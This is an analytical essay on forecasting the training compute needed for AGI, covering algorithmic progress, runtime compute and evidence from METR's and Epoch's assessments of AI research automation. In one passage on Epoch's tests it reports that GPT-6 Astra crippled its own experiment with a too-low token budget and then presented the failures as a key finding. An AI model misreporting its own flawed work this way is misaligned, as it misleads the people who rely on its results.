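2. Each improvement takes the same multiple of compute as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.
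3. The requirement is therefore GPT-4's training compute, multiplied by that factor once for each jump.
4. Only one or two more jumps are needed, so the requirement is well below 1e36.

GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2e25, a difference of nearly two orders of magnitude. Because algorithms also improved between the two, Barnett thought the difference in effective compute was closer to three orders of magnitude, which puts GPT-4 at about 3e26 2020-FLOP. The table extends both raw and effective compute, assuming that algorithms contribute about as much to each later jump.

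| Jumps after GPT-4 | Physical FLOP, with improving algorithms | 2020-FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2e27 | 3e29 |
| 2 | 2e29 | 3e32 |
| 3 | 2e31 | 3e35 |
| 4 | 2e33 | 3e38 |

Davidson's estimate of 1e36 FLOP corresponds to slightly more than three jumps, so the argument supports a lower figure only for someone who thinks three more jumps would be more than enough. Kokotajlo's 3e29 corresponds to one jump, and Barnett estimated his median was about 2.3 jumps away.

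One of Barnett's critics thought two more jumps was a reasonable best guess and translated this into four orders of magnitude, which gives 2e29 physical FLOP. The same two jumps come to 3e32 in 2020-FLOP, the unit used for the 1e36 estimate, so comparing 2e29 directly with 1e36 overstates the disagreement by about three orders of magnitude.

People who accept the method can still disagree about how many orders of magnitude are needed. Kokotajlo doubted that four orders of magnitude separated GPT-4 from a system that could work as a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times human speed, a lower target than AGI. Cotra answered that four orders of magnitude was less than two GPT generations, which seemed about right to her.

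### Weaknesses of the count

Epoch AI compared the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic gains in both, on the benchmarks people were following at the time. But nobody has measured the jumps, and Epoch AI noted that there is no single objective measure of long-term improvement, so a forecaster can't check whether two jumps were equally large or how many remain. An error of one jump changes the compute requirement by three orders of magnitude, which is Barnett's standard deviation.

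The compute needed for each jump may not be constant either. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Equal gains might therefore take less additional compute than they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A forecaster could treat the new methods as algorithmic progress, but would then have to estimate how much additional compute they are equivalent to.

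Tasks also differ in difficulty, and the last ones to be automated may be much harder than the average. Cotra thought GPT-4 was still poor at learning new things from its prompt and at coping with strange or hostile inputs. She compared this with self-driving cars, whose vision systems had seemed good enough five to ten years earlier except in rare situations. Dealing with those situations took larger vision systems and a lot of extra engineering. Kokotajlo replied that AI agents don't have to avoid every mistake if they can notice and recover from them. Cotra agreed, but expected this to take more scale and work than he did.

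Erdil was more sceptical. In his median scenario, developers would reach training runs of 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP within five to ten years, but the resulting systems would still have odd weaknesses and couldn't replace people at most tasks. He gave only a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's captured all or most of what mattered. He thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, but AI systems reached that standard sooner, in 2025. That is a reason to discount his timing, though mathematics may be easier for AI than the tasks he was most worried about.

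Cotra and Kokotajlo also disagreed about what to infer from slow commercial progress. Cotra had repeatedly overestimated how soon impressive abilities would turn into useful products, which made her more willing to believe that AI still needed much more compute. Kokotajlo thought the delays showed that building products takes time, not that the models were incapable. Davidson's definition of AGI supports Kokotajlo's view, at least for delays of up to a year.

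Fast AI progress may only mean that effective compute grew faster than forecasters expected, which wouldn't be a reason to lower the requirement. Astral Codex Ten describes how John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030. To justify a lower requirement, a forecaster would have to show that AI can do more than expected for the effective compute used to train it, and the dates when new abilities appeared aren't enough to show that.

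### What the forecasters have said since

Cotra's timelines had shortened substantially by January 2025. In a comment under *AI Timelines*, she explained that AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take people a few hours. She had also expected a good general assistant to arrive before agents could do hour-long coding tasks, but she was still waiting for one that could reliably book flights and restaurants. She counted its absence as at least some evidence for longer timelines.

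Erdil changed his mind less. AI's mathematical ability and revenue had grown faster than he expected, but he thought its ability to stay coherent and act independently over long periods was still improving roughly on trend. He had expected weakness in these abilities to hold AI back.

Kokotajlo kept his median date for AGI at 2027. In 2024, agents had done better than he expected on important benchmarks, but large new base models had arrived more slowly. He had expected a shortage of data to slow pretraining only at around GPT-6. Agents improved quickly without the new generation of models he had expected, which is another reason to be careful with the generation count.

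In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year and a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts across the board, according to a summary of her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. The second forecast implies some chance that developers could meet a requirement close to Davidson's with 2026 compute and algorithms.

Soon afterwards, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she argued that most projects lasting months or years are collections of shorter tasks, much as a school test with a hundred questions is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. If so, AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to complete much larger projects by dividing them among many copies of itself.

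She doesn't expect this to work completely, because splitting up a six-month project well enough might take two months. Her argument is also about carrying out long tasks, not training on them. But if long projects can be split up this easily, developers have less reason to train models on year-long tasks, which would weaken the case for the most compute-intensive of her original neural network anchors.

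Kokotajlo now bases his forecasts on a newer model that relies mainly on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Like Cotra's 2022 target, it is easier to reach than AGI, so an earlier date for it doesn't imply an equal reduction in the compute needed to automate all cognitive work.

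## How better algorithms and longer thinking change the figure

Davidson's estimate of 1e36 FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms. Depending on how fast algorithms have improved since then, it is equivalent to between 1.4e33 and 2e35 physical FLOP with the algorithms of late 2026.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually pick a fixed level of performance and compare how much compute methods from different years need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They used the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose success at labelling photographs helped start the deep learning boom. They rebuilt leading open-source models released up to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet, and counted the operations this took.

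The study became Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress, and Astral Codex Ten reprints what she wrote about it. EfficientNet-B0, a 2019 model, needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. Across the six models in the study, the compute needed halved roughly every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also looked at commercial software for solving a standard set of optimisation problems. On the same hardware, its solving time halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

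Cotra suspected that algorithms for transformative AI were improving more slowly than those for image recognition. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on image recognition, a narrow task with a clear score. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so the compute needed to train one could fall only as a side effect of other progress. Halving that compute might also take separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

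She therefore assumed that the requirement would halve every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total improvement by 2100 at between about two orders of magnitude, for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and about five, for the evolution anchor.

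Davidson chose his cautious doubling time of 2.5 years although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. He thought a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years. In the same summary, when arguing that superintelligence would soon follow AGI, he writes that software is already doubling about once a year.

Language models have improved faster still. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, or halves about every seven and a half months. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the rates differ because matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the big savings, whereas the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve. He cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress differed by an order of magnitude between easy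 and hard tasks.

The threefold figure also has problems. Epoch AI had few data points, combined the results of different tests, and could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. Cotra's worry about narrow measures still applies, because the estimate is about language models and nobody has trained AGI. But a language model does far more of what AGI would have to do than an image classifier does, so the threefold figure seems a much better guide than the AlexNet one.

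### Converting 1e36 to the algorithms of late 2026

The table converts the requirement over six years, from the end of 2020 to the end of 2026.

| Rate of progress | Gain in efficiency over six years | In OOMs | 1e36 2020-FLOP in late-2026 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years (Davidson's assumption) | 5.3 times | 0.7 | 2e35 |
| Doubling every 16 months (AlexNet) | 23 times | 1.4 | 4e34 |
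| Doubling every year | 64 times | 1.8 | 1.6e34 |
| Threefold every year (language models) | 729 times | 2.9 | 1.4e33 |

The highest and lowest results differ by about two orders of magnitude. This gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the original estimate but much larger than the difference between using a 2020 and a 2022 base year, and it grows every year.

At the threefold rate, six years of progress already exceed the total Cotra allowed for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors over the rest of the century, and nearly reach the three orders of magnitude she allowed for the genome and medium-horizon anchors. Either much of the progress in language models does not carry over to AGI, or her limits were too low. The second explanation seems more likely, because developers are now trying to reach AGI mainly through language models.

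The conversion may also count some progress twice. Davidson assumes that the experts of 2020 would have years to experiment, and in that time they would presumably make some of the discoveries that researchers have made since. If those discoveries account for a factor of ten, the 1e36 already includes it, and we should divide by 73 instead of 729. The requirement with late-2026 algorithms would then be 1.4e34 FLOP.

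### Alexander's case that the rate was wrong

Cotra and Davidson expected AGI later than most forecasters now do. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that this was mainly because they underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at 30% a year when efficiency was really tripling annually, rather than because their training requirement was too high. He concedes that each horizon length Cotra considered may be off by at least an order of magnitude, but thinks this matters little over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude.

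His strongest evidence is Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, and he credits its 2030 date for AGI to Epoch AI's growth figures. But Crox also lowered the training requirement. The growth figures alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Crox got a date of around 2030 only by combining the two changes, so the update doesn't support the claim that the rate explains nearly all of the error.

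The two writers also give different growth rates for effective compute. The last two columns of the table show how long it would take at each rate to cover the 11.5 orders of magnitude between the largest training run Davidson counted in 2023 and his requirement, ignoring any help from AI.

| Source of the figures | Expected growth per year | Actual growth per year | Years at the expected rate | Years at the actual rate |
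|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3.6 times | 10.7 times | 21 | 11 |
| Crox | 2.5 times | 12 times | 29 | 11 |

Alexander and Crox use nearly the same figures for actual growth. Both take Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold improvement in algorithms. Alexander multiplies it by 3.6 for the growth in physical compute and Crox by about four, which changes the total time by only about six months.

The figures for expected growth are further apart, partly because Davidson's model has no single rate. In a simplified version without AI automation, effective compute at first grows fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude). This falls to 2.5 times a year (0.4 orders of magnitude) once developers can no longer devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. Crox's 2.5 describes the interactive model at its starting settings. Alexander's 3.6 is a plausible average, but it is also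 his figure for actual growth in physical compute, so he may have repeated it by mistake.

Crox writes that AI inputs have grown about five times faster than the model assumed, a figure he gets by dividing growth of 12x a year by the assumed 2.5x. How soon developers reach the requirement depends on growth in orders of magnitude per year. By that measure, growth was about 2.7 times the assumed rate using Crox's figures and 1.9 times using Alexander's.

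Cotra spread the compute requirement over more than a dozen orders of magnitude but gave each anchor a single rate of algorithmic progress, so her model could not represent uncertainty about that rate. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, criticised the model for using single fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency, and thought this made the forecast overconfident.

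Someone who agrees with Alexander about the faster rate may also have a reason to raise the bottom of the distribution for the requirement. Suppose a developer finishes a training run of 1e27 physical FLOP at the end of 2026. That is 5e27 2020-FLOP at Davidson's assumed rate, but 7e29 at the threefold rate, which is more than twice the 3e29 that Kokotajlo used as his median in 2021. If the resulting system still can't do all cognitive work, its failure is evidence against a wider range of low requirements at the threefold rate than at Davidson's.

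### Whether effective compute is a stable unit

All these conversions assume that an algorithmic improvement saves the same fraction of compute in a training run of any size, but the savings from many improvements vary with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" network, which uses only some of its parameters for each input, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 1e20 FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 1e25 FLOP.

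If the advantage in this example kept growing at the same pace, it would reach a factor of about 30 at 1e33 FLOP, compared with 1.1 and 4 in the smaller runs. Researchers measure efficiency at the scales they can afford, so they may be underestimating how much compute the inventions since 2020 would save in a run large enough for AGI. In that case, the estimate of 1.4e33 FLOP would be too high. But nobody has tested any of these methods near that scale, and their advantage could just as well level off.

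Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms without more hardware. He concludes that dependence on scale makes this somewhat less likely, but that the effect is probably small because AI companies seem to measure their progress every few months. This argument is weaker for a base-year conversion, because at Alexander's rate for physical compute, training runs grew by more than three orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2026, and the requirement is several orders of magnitude larger still.

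Efficiency also depends on the task. If developers buy many worked solutions to maths problems, their next model may reach a given maths score with much less compute, and a study based on that score would record rapid algorithmic progress. Training the model to negotiate a contract might still take just as much compute. AGI has to do every cognitive task, so the relevant gain is the one for whichever task is hardest to train, which researchers haven't measured. As a result, even if 1e36 2020-FLOP is right, it can't be converted exactly into 2026-FLOP.

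### What OpenAI's loss data add

Pretraining loss might seem a better measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is about seven times as steep as the first. Other ways of fitting the trend make it four to ten times as steep, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll.

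The standard growth figures fit the period before the break just as poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. At 10.7 times a year, effective compute should have grown several hundredfold in that time.

OpenAI may have trained the later models to the same loss with far less compute, which would be the kind of algorithmic progress Hernandez and Brown measured. Or it may have used as much compute as before, and pretraining stopped improving. The published chart plots loss against time, so it doesn't show which happened. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data but would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would largely settle the question.

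A lower loss on OpenAI's code could also have causes that have little to do with efficiency. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily being better at anything else. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can change the average loss per token. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

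Anthropic's figures are some evidence that the acceleration is real. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat beforehand, while Anthropic's had kept falling. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter from METR who says that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

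The threefold rate may therefore be too low for 2026. If algorithms became ten times as efficient that year instead of three times, the converted requirement would fall from 1.4e33 to 4e32 FLOP. One such year would change the requirement by only half an order of magnitude, but several in a row would make any fixed conversion useless.

### Thinking longer in place of more training

A developer can also get better answers from a system without more training compute, by having it reason at length before answering or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Davidson includes this in his model as a way to reach full automation sooner. He estimates that it would cut the training compute required by one to three orders of magnitude, from 1e36 2020-FLOP to between 1e33 and 1e35. The model already makes this adjustment, so a user who also lowered the 1e36 requirement would count the reduction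 twice.

The saving is possible because hardware that can train AGI in a year can also run an enormous number of copies of it. A rough calculation puts the limit of this saving at about 1e34 FLOP, assuming that each tenfold cut in training compute makes the system think ten times as long about each task. With 1e34 FLOP instead of 1e36, the Chinchilla rule gives a model a tenth of the size, which needs about 1e15 FLOP per second to run. Hardware that could train this model in a year could run about 300 billion copies. Each copy would take 100 times as long on each task, so together they would do as much work as about three billion people, roughly the world's workforce.

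With 1e33 FLOP, the same calculation gives the equivalent of only about 100 million people. AI could then perform every cognitive task, but the developer would not have enough hardware to replace everyone who does them. The exchange rate is invented, and a more favorable one would allow a larger saving.

Since Davidson wrote, reasoning models have shown that longer thinking can make up for a good deal of pretraining. In Lorica's comparison, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Ivanov's figures for open-weight models allow a rough guess at how much effective compute those 22 points are worth. The best of the open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, of which about 6.4 came with lower loss. If their effective compute grew by about one order of magnitude a year, as Epoch AI's figures imply for the industry, 22 points correspond to about 1.7 orders of magnitude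 based on the full annual gain, or about 3.5 based only on the part that came with lower loss.

This roughly matches Davidson's range, but it depends on several assumptions and a single pair of models. Part of the saving also comes from training rather than runtime, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to reason well. The comparison is still evidence against Alexander's view in Astral Codex Ten that the arrival of longer thinking in 2024 probably had too small an effect to notice on a scale of orders of magnitude.

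Some systems benefit more than others from extra thinking time. In METR's 2024 tests on research engineering problems, the best AI systems matched people who had about four hours, but people improved much more when both had longer. METR later suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, which implies that the amount of training compute that extra runtime compute can replace isn't fixed. Developers can increase that amount with further training, but that training also uses compute.

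Longer thinking does not fully replace pretraining. According to overfeed.news's summary of OpenAI's account of its loss data, chain-of-thought reasoning helps a model do more with what it has learned but does not reduce its loss. A task that requires knowledge or skills missing from the training data may therefore still need a larger training run.

The speed-up from reasoning may have been a single event at each company. Epoch AI dates the faster growth in its capability index to April 2024 and finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's measurements of task length in October 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the index by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that reasoning also caused Anthropic's acceleration, which many people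 attribute to AI helping with AI research. If the blogger is right, developers have already had much of the speed-up, and it would be a mistake to expect another each year.

Davidson's saving of one to three orders of magnitude would lower the converted requirement of 1.4e33 FLOP to between 1.4e30 and 1.4e32. This assumes that the threefold annual gain from better algorithms doesn't already include the benefits of reasoning. A forecaster who measures algorithmic progress by scores on difficult tests will have already counted some of those benefits, and should deduct less for runtime compute.

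## Estimates from the share of work AI can already do

A forecaster who knows roughly what share of cognitive tasks today's AI can perform, and how much compute went into it, can work backwards through Davidson's model to estimate the training requirement. John Crox did this in his 2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model and got about 1e32 FLOP instead of 1e36.

### Running the model backwards

Counted in orders of magnitude, the calculation is a single sum:

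Requirement = effective compute of today's AI + distance from today's share of tasks to 100%

Davidson's best guess is that going from AI that can perform 20% of tasks to AI that can perform 100% takes four orders of magnitude more training compute. Crox estimates that going from 1% to 20% in the same model takes another two. If an AI trained with 1e28 FLOP could perform 20% of tasks, full automation would require 1e32 FLOP. If it could perform only 1%, full automation would require 1e34 FLOP.

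The same figures can be used to test Davidson's original estimates, a requirement of 1e36 FLOP and a gap of 10,000. Under those estimates, AI can perform 20% of tasks after a training run of 1e32 FLOP and 1% after a run of 1e30. Crox puts the best models of late 2024 at about 1e27, a thousand times below the 1% threshold. If the share keeps shrinking at the same rate below 1%, those models should have been able to do about 0.01% of the work. For a researcher paid $500,000 a year, that is about $50 worth of work a year. Anyone who thinks the models could do much more has to lower the requirement, widen the gap or assign the models more effective compute.

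Cotra's low-end update ruled out small compute requirements because transformative AI had not yet appeared. Crox instead argues against large requirements, on the grounds that AI can already do some cognitive work.

### How Crox got 1e32

Crox estimates that companies could have automated between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks with the systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His central estimate is 2.5%. METR had found that GPT-4o and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as a fairly good researcher working for 30 minutes on software, cybersecurity and machine learning tasks. In METR's research engineering tests, the best systems matched people working for about four hours and cost roughly a tenth as much. AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed disagreed about how soon AI would take over much of their work, but they expected software engineering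 to go first.

This evidence doesn't give a percentage, because a model that can do 30-minute tasks might do a large or a small part of a job, depending on how much of the job comes in pieces of that size. Crox concedes that the share is hard to ground empirically. As a sanity check, he suggests that 1% would mean researchers were willing to pay about $500 a month for AI help with their core tasks ($6,000 a year, or just over 1% of a $500,000 salary), and he thinks they would probably pay more. But people also pay for tools that help with a task but can't do it on their own.

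He then estimated the models' effective compute. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to put its training run at about 3e25 physical FLOP. Allowing for a threefold improvement in algorithms each year since 2022, Crox got about 5e26 effective FLOP. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so he guessed them from the prices the companies charge, which gave about 5e26 effective FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1e27 for o1. Prices also depend on profit margins, so these figures could easily be several times too high or too low, and any error changes the estimated compute requirement by the same factor.

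On a logarithmic scale, 2.5% is about 0.6 OOMs above 1%, which leaves 5.4 OOMs. Starting from 1e27, that gives about 2.4e32 FLOP, and Crox uses 2e32. He measures compute in 2022-FLOP, while Davidson's report uses 2020-FLOP. At 0.4 OOMs of algorithmic progress a year, 2e32 2022-FLOP is about 1.3e33 2020-FLOP, so the reduction is closer to three OOMs than four.

Crox replaced 1e36 with 2e32 in Epoch AI's interactive version of the model and left the gap unchanged. He had worked out the 2e32 figure beforehand, so the simulation is not evidence for it. Oddly, the simulation implied that a 2025 AI model with ten times GPT-4's compute and algorithms ten times as good could already automate about 20% of research tasks. Crox attributes this to the shape of Epoch's automation curve, which rises from 0% to 5% with only four times more effective compute. He expects a smoother rise in practice.

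The estimate also uses the observed share of AI research tasks, 2.5%, to calculate the requirement for all tasks. Davidson's thresholds are slightly lower for research, so the calculated requirement is slightly too low.

### The conservative and aggressive cases

In his conservative case, Crox lowers the share to 1% and increases the distance between 1% and 100% from six OOMs to eight, to allow for a long tail of difficult tasks. The requirement is then 1e35 FLOP, only a tenth of Davidson's. In the aggressive case, the share is 10% and the distance is 4.5 OOMs, which by the same arithmetic gives about 2e30 FLOP.

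The table applies the calculation to other combinations. It uses 1e27 for the effective compute of the late-2024 models and assumes that a third of the distance lies below 20%, as in Davidson's best guess.

| Share AI could perform in late 2024 | 4.5 OOMs from 1% to 100% | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs | 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3e31 | 1e33 | 1e35 | 1e37 |
| 2.5% | 1e31 | 2e32 | 1.5e34 | 1e36 |
| 10% | 2e30 | 3e31 | 9e32 | 3e34 |

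Crox describes his result as fairly robust to different estimates of the share, and the table supports this. With a distance of six OOMs, raising the share tenfold lowers the requirement by only 1.5 OOMs. The result is much more sensitive to the distance. Crox took the distance from Davidson, who estimated it from seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. The method therefore still relies partly on the kind of biological comparison that critics of the 1e36 estimate distrust.

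Crox acknowledges most of these weaknesses. He says the true share could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%, and that the distance from 1% to 100% could be as short as one order of magnitude or as long as twelve. With a share of 2.5%, those two distances give requirements of 8e27 and 6e37 FLOP. In response to the worry that "percentage of tasks" is a poor measure of ability, he cites Davidson's remark that a sceptic can treat it as an arbitrary scale on which AI improves between now and AGI. An arbitrary scale is enough for describing takeoff, but the inversion requires measuring where AI is on that scale now.

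The post drew few objections, none of them to the 2e32, and one reader couldn't understand why such careful work had attracted so little discussion. When another suggested that an estimate in the post was turning out too low, Crox agreed that data centres would probably cost more than he had assumed. But he pointed out that GPT-4.5 cost only about $400 million to train, by Epoch AI's estimate, in a year when OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute. If a single run takes about 5% of a company's compute budget instead of half, his forecasts for training runs may still hold. He conceded that the model then can't be used to determine whether companies could afford everything else.

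### A lower requirement or a wider gap

The table also shows why one observation can't determine the compute requirement. A share of 2.5% and a distance of ten OOMs also give an estimate of 1e36. Nearly seven of those ten OOMs would lie between 20% and 100%, compared with four in Davidson's best guess. He paired a gap of six OOMs with a requirement of 1e39, so seven is wide for 1e36 but not absurd. In that case, AI would become useful early, but the last tasks would remain unautomated for a very long time.

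Davidson faced the same ambiguity when he checked his simulations against the AI of 2023. He kept the requirement and adjusted the gap, while Crox did the opposite.

Davidson's best guesses imply that AI reaches 2.5% at about 4e30 FLOP, 3.6 OOMs above the 1e27 that Crox assigned to models at that level. How this correction should be divided between the requirement for full automation and the distance from 2.5% to 100% depends on how uncertain each estimate was. Davidson's distribution implies a standard deviation of roughly four OOMs for the requirement. If the standard deviation for the distance is two OOMs, an illustrative figure, and the two errors are independent, the correction divides in proportion to their variances, 16 to 4. The requirement then falls by 2.9 OOMs, to about 1e33 FLOP, and the distance widens by 0.7 OOMs.

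But Davidson expects high requirements to go with wide gaps. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the whole correction applies to the requirement, as in Crox's calculation. Lowering the requirement therefore seems more natural for someone who starts from Davidson's uncertainty, though someone with independent reasons to expect a long tail of hard tasks could reasonably disagree.

A second observation, at a different amount of compute, would help distinguish between the two explanations. If effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year, the rate Crox took from Epoch AI, the leading models of late 2026 have an effective compute of about 1.4e29 FLOP. The next table shows what each combination predicts, assuming that above 20% the share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

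| Requirement | Distance from 1% to 100% | Predicted share, late 2024 | Predicted share, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 6 OOMs | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 1e36 | 10 OOMs | 2.5% | 17% |
| 2e32 | 6 OOMs | 2.5% | 35% |

The original pair should be easy to tell from the other two, but choosing between 17% and 35% would take a much better measurement than Crox had in 2024.

### AI research at Anthropic

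The most detailed evidence about research tasks comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

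Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much that evidence should narrow the range.

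Getting from a doubled pace to a share of tasks requires estimating how much more productive the researchers have become. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that progress depends on both training compute and algorithms, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour input must have grown by the square of that speedup, about four to nine times. Ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, so she guesses that the boost is now about tenfold. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold.

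Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the rate at which Anthropic's contributors merge code, which was eight times as high per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, they are √8, or about 2.8, times as productive under a standard economic model. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 to allow for wordier and less useful code. He also cites a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which researchers must be 3.5 times as productive to double overall progress, far less than Cotra's factor of ten.

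Even with the productivity figure settled, the share remains open. If AI instantly does part of the work in the same proportions as before, a 3.5-fold gain means it has taken over 1 − 1/3.5, or 71%, of the tasks. But researchers with cheap AI labour will use much more of whatever it is good at. In Kwa's type of model, if AI performs a share s of tasks and does M times as much of them, while people move to the rest, then:

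Productivity gain = M^s ÷ (1 − s)^(1 − s)

AI that performs only a quarter of the tasks, but does 63 times as much of them, also gives a gain of 3.5. If AI made people faster at every task but couldn't finish any of them, its share under Davidson's definition would be zero. For reasons like these, Crox himself suggests that it might be better for future models to represent the speed-up of research directly.

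Asking researchers how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem. Kwa recalls a 2025 METR experiment in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things, and thought its results were of little use for judging risk. METR (2026), in a survey that asks about speed and value separately, also points out that people may report a large gain in speed on tasks that were not worth doing before. Experiments can also underestimate the speed-up. In a later round of METR's experiments, 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so METR (2026) thinks its measured speed-up is probably too low.

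Still, none of this evidence fits easily with AI that can do only 0.3% of the work. Even at the lowest of METR's alternatives, 1.1 times the old pace, Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers are 1.2 times as productive. If AI is the cause, that suggests it can do at least a few percent of the work. The evidence counts fairly strongly against the combination of 1e36 FLOP and a gap of 10,000, but it is much less useful for determining which of the two numbers is wrong.

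### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Models did much worse in tests at Epoch AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on jobs that the staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, by the same standards as people. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees.

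Putting 65% into Crox's calculation would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues explain that the models may have met the easier criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these pieces of work if a person had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

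An estimate of zero would also be wrong. The researchers had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out tasks that AI can already do makes the measured share too low. Davidson's definition also gives an organisation up to a year to rearrange its work around the AI, whereas Epoch tested the models on its tasks more or less as they stood.

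Epoch's results may be more informative about the gap. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. If the tasks they fail are much harder to train for than the ones they pass, the gap to 100% is large and full automation would take more compute than Crox's figure. Epoch's results are also a reason for caution about METR's, because METR measured the acceleration with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Hong found that even the two models at the top of Epoch's index fell short of the employee standard.

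Some of the disagreement may come from testing different systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could read the data as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models METR included rule this out. Anthropic's researchers work with those internal models, which Epoch's staff don't use.

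### Other measures and a calculation for 2026

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring a share directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, most of which have visual results, and people judge whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. According to CAIS's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, partly because the software around the models improved. Such a steep rise would suggest a narrow gap if the projects were typical of all cognitive work. But projects of similar difficulty tend to become feasible at about the same time, so the rise could be just as steep even if a lot of harder work remains.

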